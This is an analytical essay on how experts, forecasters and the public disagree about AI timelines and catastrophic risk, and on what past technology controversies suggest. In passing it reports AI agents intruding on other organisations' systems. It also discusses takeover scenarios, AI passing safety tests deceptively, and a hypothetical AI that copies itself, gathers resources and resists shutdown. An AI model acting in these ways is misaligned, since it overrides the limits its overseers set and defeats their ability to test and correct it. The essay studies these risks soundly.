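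The groups were much closer on other matters. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried experts put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing; the worried group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

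Since then, some evidence of the kind the sceptics wanted may have arrived. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show whether the sceptics count such incidents as power-seeking or as ordinary security failures.

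### Asking researchers the same question

The wording of most surveys of AI researchers changes each time. The best exception is a series by the research group AI Impacts, which asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task |
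|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and the expected date became 13 years earlier while the median estimate of danger stayed the same. Some of the change in dates may come from the sample, because the 2022 survey invited authors from two venues and the 2023 survey from six. But the change of venues can't easily explain why only one of the two answers changed.

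The 5% is the median of widely differing answers. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, while nearly half put it at 10% or more. The figures are also rough. When the survey asked some researchers about extinction, or similarly severe disempowerment, from AI advances of any kind, the median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the second event is a special case of the first. More than four in five of the researchers invited in 2022 and 2023 never replied, so nobody knows how worried they are.

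Surveys from 2026 suggest more alarm, but they did not repeat this question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, which is an opinion on policy. *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a July study whose respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI within five years at 20%. The headline says that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which is a different finding. The 20% figure alone does not show how far apart the respondents were.

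### Forecasts of speed have moved towards the fast pole

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. One question, asked twice, nine months apart, had respondents rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers.

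| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Many of the same people answered both times, so the groups did converge, but not on a middle view. Both groups' answers rose, and the superforecasters ended slightly above where the experts had begun. The public's answers hardly changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, who moved by more than a point, 15 percent of the total went up and 11 percent went down.

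They had reason to raise their estimates, because AI had progressed faster than they forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

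Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he rated his own forecasts as too slow as well. The test was short and covered a period of unusually rapid progress. Still, the result weakens one of the sceptics' reasons for calm, because those in the 2023 project relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

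Some well-known people have moved in the same direction. If asked earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is mathematics. AI won an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. Mathematicians value new concepts as well as proofs, and AI has shown little sign of producing new concepts. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly needs to know whether a new training recipe works. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was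 progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI.

Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. But he has changed his view on whether AI needs those abilities to speed up AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains more sceptical. In April 2025 Erdil was on an episode of Patel's podcast titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do whatever people can). By November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would by the end of 2028 produce systems better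 than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought even 20% was high enough to call for a serious plan.

The alarmed side briefly moved towards its critics on timing, then moved back. When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, was 2028. By that November it was 2030, and his two co-authors had also moved theirs back, from 2031 to 2035 and 2033. A year later he thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

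The critics have made some concessions too. In their joint statement of November 2025, Kapoor and colleagues agreed with Kokotajlo's group that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. In return, Kokotajlo's group accepted that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI. The statement came out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

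But the two sides had converged on a forecast that was probably too slow. All of them expected that in early 2029 the world would still look much as it did, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 have already put the second part in doubt, though people may argue about whether proofs count as science.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but they had not softened their view of the bottlenecks. They seem to have changed their view of AI's capabilities but not of how quickly those capabilities change the world.

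These individuals are not a representative sample. Three of the changes became news because Patel hosts a popular podcast, and someone who quietly became less impressed by AI would attract less attention. The repeated surveys are better evidence, and they show a shift in the same direction.

### Why the estimates of danger are still far apart

People can move closer on how soon very powerful AI will arrive while staying far apart on how dangerous it would be, because the chance of a catastrophe depends both on the chance that such AI arrives and on the chance that it then causes one.

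Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is on the alarmed side. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Under the definition quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. The next week he said the risk over the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence in that year at perhaps a third unless the industry slows (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

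If a takeover requires superintelligence, those two figures imply that a superintelligence built in the coming year would take over about 30% of the time. Someone who accepted this 30% but gave Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion would estimate the risk at 6%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports much lower estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose forecast for an AI-related catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. A panel member who held the 0.3% estimate and accepted Erdil's 20% would have to believe that the resulting AI would lead to catastrophe only about 1.5% of the time. That is a twentieth of Christiano's implied figure, so the panel member and Christiano would still disagree widely if they agreed on timing. The comparison is rough, since a catastrophe and a takeover are different events.

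The Institute contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and reports that he gave a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction. The gap between him and the panel is still large.

It is hard to tell whether Christiano has become more worried overall or only expects the danger sooner. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. A 10% risk in a single year is compatible with that figure if most of the danger falls within a few years. He also does not think the technical problem is close to being solved. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he believes no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

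People can also expect AI to matter more without expecting it to do more harm. The superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance the most between 2025 and 2026, yet 69.8 percent of them predicted a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts the figure was 57.5 percent, and among the public it was 42 percent. Those answers show which direction people think is most likely, so someone could expect a good outcome and still fear a 10 percent chance of disaster.

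Views on speed have moved towards one side's position, while estimates of the danger remain apart. New evidence about speed appears every month, and both sides interpret it similarly. Evidence about a takeover is much scarcer if, as with self-copying nanomachines, the danger begins only with systems that nobody has built. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

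### The public and the two parties

American opinion has become cautious and is not evenly divided. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording may explain much of that range. In one of the polls, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Respondents to another poll, from September, wanted to slow development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

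Slowing down AI development is a middle position between stopping and racing, but support for it does not show how dangerous people think AI is, because many supporters may be thinking of their jobs.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but this has reversed. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent, and in the 2026 polls that reported answers by party, Democrats were more worried. The later polls asked different questions, so the exact size of the shift is unclear. Its timing fits the idea that voters take cues from their leaders, since President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. If so, partisanship may now divide Americans over AI as it did over climate change, though as recently as October concern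 about jobs was bipartisan and Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

### Do the laboratories agree on slowing down?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked only for the ability to slow down, so people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed could sign. In September, after the intrusions by AI agents, Amodei went further and called for moderating the pace.

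On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

They suggest measuring models by perplexity, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A limit would therefore set a score that no company's models could go below unless the company met the conditions.

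Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks, and so let them keep making their systems more capable while staying within the limit. The two companies appear to agree on the aim, but a limit is of little use until they also agree on the measurement.

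Their agreement also does not bring the opposite sides of the dispute together. Both companies already say superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and both are trying to build very powerful AI. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He argues that if an adversary stole the methods, a laboratory that slowed down for safety would fall behind. He expects fixing the security to take months, perhaps as many as 12, and admits few people share his view. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, and criticise people who treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe.

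Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world will need a treaty on superintelligence. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In September, Trump responded that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

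## Do past disputes predict how the one over AI will go?

Nobody has much direct evidence about how dangerous very powerful AI would be, so people often look to earlier technologies. Many sceptics argue that predictions of catastrophe have failed before, so this one probably will too. That record is a good reason to demand a complete argument from anyone who predicts disaster, but it is weak evidence about the size of the danger. The four disputes described earlier are more useful for forecasting how people will argue about AI, and they suggest that different parts of the dispute will end in different ways.

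### The argument from failed fears

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the fear of AI as one more in a long line of mistaken panics. A magazine announced an age of famine in 1964, and in the early 1970s some writers thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity.

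Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He dates the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly by bombing from the air. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, overpopulation, running out of resources, pollution, global warming and nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests.

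Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern each time. Thinkers describe a process that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Then they or their followers claim, on much weaker grounds, that it will go that far within a decade or two. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, although nobody has refuted the original reasoning. He thinks people who warn about AI make the same leap from what is possible to what is coming soon, but he also says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

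In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that such failures happen partly because gloomy forecasters underrate the laws, customs and open criticism that let societies adapt to new machines. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism during the First World War, when the wireless was the latest technology, whereas today's democracies have not put cameras in every bedroom, though they could. Pinker also thinks people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control without testing it.

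Without an explanation like Pinker's, a run of failed predictions could be a coincidence. But adaptation takes time, and the alarmed camp's main worry is that AI will advance too fast for people to adapt. Pinker was also confident partly because AI systems at the time could not reason abstractly or step by step. That reason no longer holds, since AI systems can now prove difficult theorems.

Landau-Taylor's history contains about eight popular fears, none of which came true in full. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next one will. If something has happened in none of *n* similar cases, and nobody knew beforehand how common it was, the chance of it happening next time under this rule is 1 in *n* + 2, or 10% for eight cases. Someone who already believed that such disasters are very rare would put it much lower. But a researcher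 could accept the whole record and still hold an estimate that most people would find alarming.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. Even if the record of past disputes led someone to cut their estimate of that risk from 10% to 1%, the estimate would still be far above the limit. One objection is that such reasoning would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a terrible outcome. Price accepts the point but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny.

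### Why failed warnings prove less than they seem to

Some past warnings about new technologies came true. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee, as algon33 noted in *the doomers were right*. The blogger Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people can just as easily list dangers that others took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He added that even the coffee example is doubtful, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and coffee houses did help cause revolutions. Alexander admitted that his own side uses the same kind of argument when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

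This is a good answer to anyone who cites coffee as evidence. It is a weaker answer to Landau-Taylor, who lists fears about the end of civilisation, because tobacco and leaded petrol never threatened to end it.

But several of the failures on the sceptics' lists are only partial. Baldwin was wrong only about the end of civilisation. The war he predicted came, bombers burned whole cities, and by Landau-Taylor's own figure about seven percent of Europeans died. The warning about nuclear winter was about the effects of a large nuclear war, which has not happened. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million, but the World Health Organization has estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

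Precautions can also make a true warning look false. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes a critic who cited the ozone scare of the 1980s as a disaster that never happened, although it was averted partly because governments acted. Landau-Taylor makes a similar concession about pollution, crediting cleaner air and rivers to equipment that wealthy countries made industry install.

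However, anyone whose prediction of harm fails can say that the warning worked, so this reply needs evidence that the precaution made the difference. That evidence is good for ozone, because governments limited the gases that scientists had linked to the damage, but poor for recombinant DNA, because the K-12 bacterium would have been harmless anyway. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson adds that when researchers take a step that might destroy everything and nothing happens, they may have judged the risk well or been lucky.

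A further problem is that nobody lives to record a disaster that kills everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how much this can distort an estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in some period, and humanity would survive one only 10% of the time. Of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive on only 5 of those 50. An eruption therefore appears in the history of 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%. People who relied on their own history would put the chance of an eruption at 9% when it was 50%. If eruptions always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

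*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* suggests a way around this problem for cosmic disasters. If they were very frequent, nearly all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, so our late arrival is evidence that they are not. Nobody has a comparable check for dangers that people create themselves. Philosophers also dispute Ćirković and colleagues' proposed correction, partly because people are more likely to exist where disasters are rare. The correction does little to defend most of the failed prophecies, since the famines or pollution they predicted would have left many survivors to describe them.

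Repeated warnings about one technology are a separate issue, which Alexander illustrates with an example in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it, feels fine, and moves on to higher doses. Suppose the doctor initially thought the drug was equally likely to become deadly at 100, 200, 300 or 400 milligrams, or at none of these doses, so that each possibility had a 20% chance. Once the patient has survived 200 milligrams, the three remaining possibilities have a 33% chance each. The chance that the drug is deadly at any of these doses has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that the next dose is deadly has risen from 20% to 33%.

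Someone who warned about each new AI model could be in the doctor's position. If their warnings didn't come true, that would be a reason to think AI somewhat safer overall, but not to relax about the next model. But if they had said that a particular model would cause a disaster and it didn't, they were wrong.

### How AI compares with the four disputes

Some people think AI is too new to compare with earlier technologies at all. The economist Tyler Cowen has stressed that its future is radically uncertain. Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that it will be fine. Comparing the features that affected how earlier disputes ended is more useful than counting how many fears came true.

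| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | GM crops | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tests settle the danger before harm? | Yes, for K-12 | For particles, but not for self-copying machines | Mostly, for eating them | No, people used it first | For some harms, but not yet for loss of control |
| Is the harm reversible? | Feared harm was not | Partly for particles, not for machines | Mostly, but resistant weeds persist | Partly | Partly now, but not after a takeover |
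| Does the technology stand still? | Nearly | Each particle does | Nearly, with two main traits | No | No |
| How few are the actors? | Hundreds of laboratories | Many companies | A few seed firms, many farmers | A few platforms | A few leaders, many followers |
| Can a trusted body rule? | Yes, NIH | Partly | In some countries | No | No |
| How much money is at stake? | Little at first | Moderate | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |
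| Have parties taken sides? | No | No | Partly, in Europe | Mostly not | Increasingly, in the United States |

Developers can test a model for bias, or for how much it would help someone build a weapon, before they release it. They cannot yet test whether a superintelligence would obey people, because none exists, and a capable system might behave well just to pass the test. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 suggest that existing tests do not catch every problem in time. A company can withdraw a faulty product, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and after an AI takeover, people would have no chance to try again.

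AI also changes much faster than E. coli K-12 did, and it has advanced faster than experts forecast. Safety findings about one model may therefore be out of date before critics finish checking them.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But others are close behind, and President Trump cites a race with China as his reason for refusing to slow down. Price points out that in 1986, when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA had officials whose job was to weigh the warning. They dismissed it, and seven people died. When Price wrote in 2023, no body had that job for AI. Governments have since begun to test models, but no institution has the trust of both camps.

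According to *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* in Harvard International Review, most scientists splicing genes in the 1970s worked at universities, while most leading AI developers work for private companies. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, citing competition as well as safety. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and started an AI company soon after. Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do.

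The term "AI" also covers many different things, as "nanotechnology" did. Parson puts AI among the technologies whose names are so broad that people argue about the label, and rules aimed at it regulate the wrong things. A chatbot for teenagers and a system that designs other AI systems would have different entries in the table.

### What each resemblance predicts

If researchers find cheap tests that both sides accept in advance, specialists could agree on one side's position within a few years, as biologists did on K-12. Such agreement is most likely on narrow questions, such as whether a given model makes it easier for a novice to produce a dangerous virus. Researchers would have to repeat the tests for every new model. Parson thinks the risks of research were easier to manage because funding agencies controlled the research and the scientists knew one another. Neither is true of competing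 companies.

Where people mainly object to large firms or to a way of life, the dispute over AI should resemble the one over GM crops. Specialists might agree that an AI system is safe while the public kept objecting to lost jobs or to a few companies holding so much power. Governments in different regions would then write different rules, and the two sides might settle for something like a label. The division could be less sharp over AI, though, because people who use it at work or school benefit directly, whereas shoppers saw no benefit from GM soya.

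If AI harms users early, the dispute over it is more likely to follow the same pattern as the one over social media. Researchers would argue for years about whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier or whether lonely people use chatbots more. Meanwhile, governments would set age limits and courts would hear lawsuits.

The dispute over AI is unlikely to fade as the one over self-copying nanomachines did, unless AI progress stalls. Earlier in 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that people had moved on from talk of extinction and were using AI to plan children's birthday parties. But by November, Christiano was warning of an AI takeover within three years, and majorities in several polls thought AI was moving too fast. If Landau-Taylor is right that the public stops fearing a predicted apocalypse after twenty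 or thirty years, a fear that became popular after ChatGPT's release in 2022 should fade between about 2042 and 2052.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

Some AI researchers have copied the way biologists handled recombinant DNA. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting on AI at Asilomar. It led to 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have signed. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the principles were among the first public ones for AI and influenced many later ones. The institute cited them in its 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

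The biologists paused first, then met, and within about a year NIH had made their recommendations conditions for funding. The AI researchers wrote principles first and asked for a pause six years later, but companies kept developing more powerful models.

Blue and Hogan find the principles vague. One calls for a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers without explaining what would make it healthy. Another would give people rights over data they generate but does not cover data that others collect about them. Their main objection is to self-regulation. They argue that when the people who build a technology decide which risks to discuss, the public and regulators can only react. Some of the original organisers had reached a similar conclusion in 2000, when they met again with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that the 1975 model was no longer suitable,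 because scientists now had commercial interests, opinions about biotechnology had polarised, and assurances about containment had not answered the objections to GM food.

The critics are right that a meeting of insiders cannot decide what the public should want. But a more democratic meeting in 2017 would not have settled the AI dispute the way the recombinant DNA dispute was settled in the 1970s. Biologists came to agree because they had evidence about K-12, and they followed the rules largely because NIH controlled their grants. The AI researchers at Asilomar had no comparable evidence, and no funder had comparable control over them.

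Historians also warn against relying on Asilomar alone. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser compare AI with nuclear secrecy, biotechnology and forensic science, and find that each exposes a different problem. In 1939 Szilard asked physicists to hold back papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that such papers were disappearing from an American journal, took this as proof that fission mattered, and pressed his government harder to act. AI laboratories that stopped publishing could alert their rivals in the same way.

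The lie detector spread outside the one place where people controlled its use. American courts mostly refused its results as evidence from the 1920s, but by 1983 employers were giving job applicants and staff more than a million tests a year. Facial recognition has spread in a similar way, although an American government agency found that most of the systems it tested were far more likely to falsely match people from some groups than from others. False matches were more than 100 times as common for West African men as for Eastern European men.

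Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that researchers have rarely, if ever, policed themselves well enough, and that outsiders should take part in oversight and review it regularly. They chose their three cases, all mainly American, to teach lessons about governance, so the comparison can help people think of ways that AI policy might go wrong, but not estimate how likely each is.

### What would count as evidence in the next few years

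Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would by default kill everyone. A review in Lawfare finds that their case depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People could learn something about the first and third in the next few years.

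The best evidence of convergence on a middle view would come from asking the participants in the 2023 project their original questions again. If the sceptics, who finished at a median of 0.12%, and the worried experts, who finished at 20%, both now gave answers near 3%, and still did a few years later, they would have converged. A similar average from a new set of people would be much weaker evidence. Another good sign would be if the two groups wrote down in advance what a test result would mean and then both moved in the agreed direction.

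The alarmed side would be winning if sceptics raised their estimates of the risk after an AI system, outside any test, copied itself, gathered resources and resisted shutdown. The case would be stronger still if safety methods worked less well as models became more capable. But Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book, doubt that a clear warning will come. They expect any disaster that people survive to involve a much less capable AI, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. Sceptics could then blame the accident on a crude system. Because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a clear warning, years without one would not reassure them.

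The sceptics would need more than a few years without a catastrophe to win the dispute. Suppose AI outperformed experts at nearly everything and ran important systems for several years, and investigators who looked hard for hidden goals found none. If worried experts then lowered their estimates of the risk to about 1%, the dispute would have ended close to the sceptics' view. If no such AI existed by the end of 2029, that would count heavily against Christiano's three-year warning but only slightly against the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous.

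The division over AI would seem likely to last if each new incident increased the fears of people already worried, while sceptics treated it as an ordinary security failure or as proof that safeguards work. Another sign would be agreement on when superintelligence will arrive but not on what it would do. A third would be a widening gap in opinion between Republicans and Democrats, especially among people who had read the same test results.
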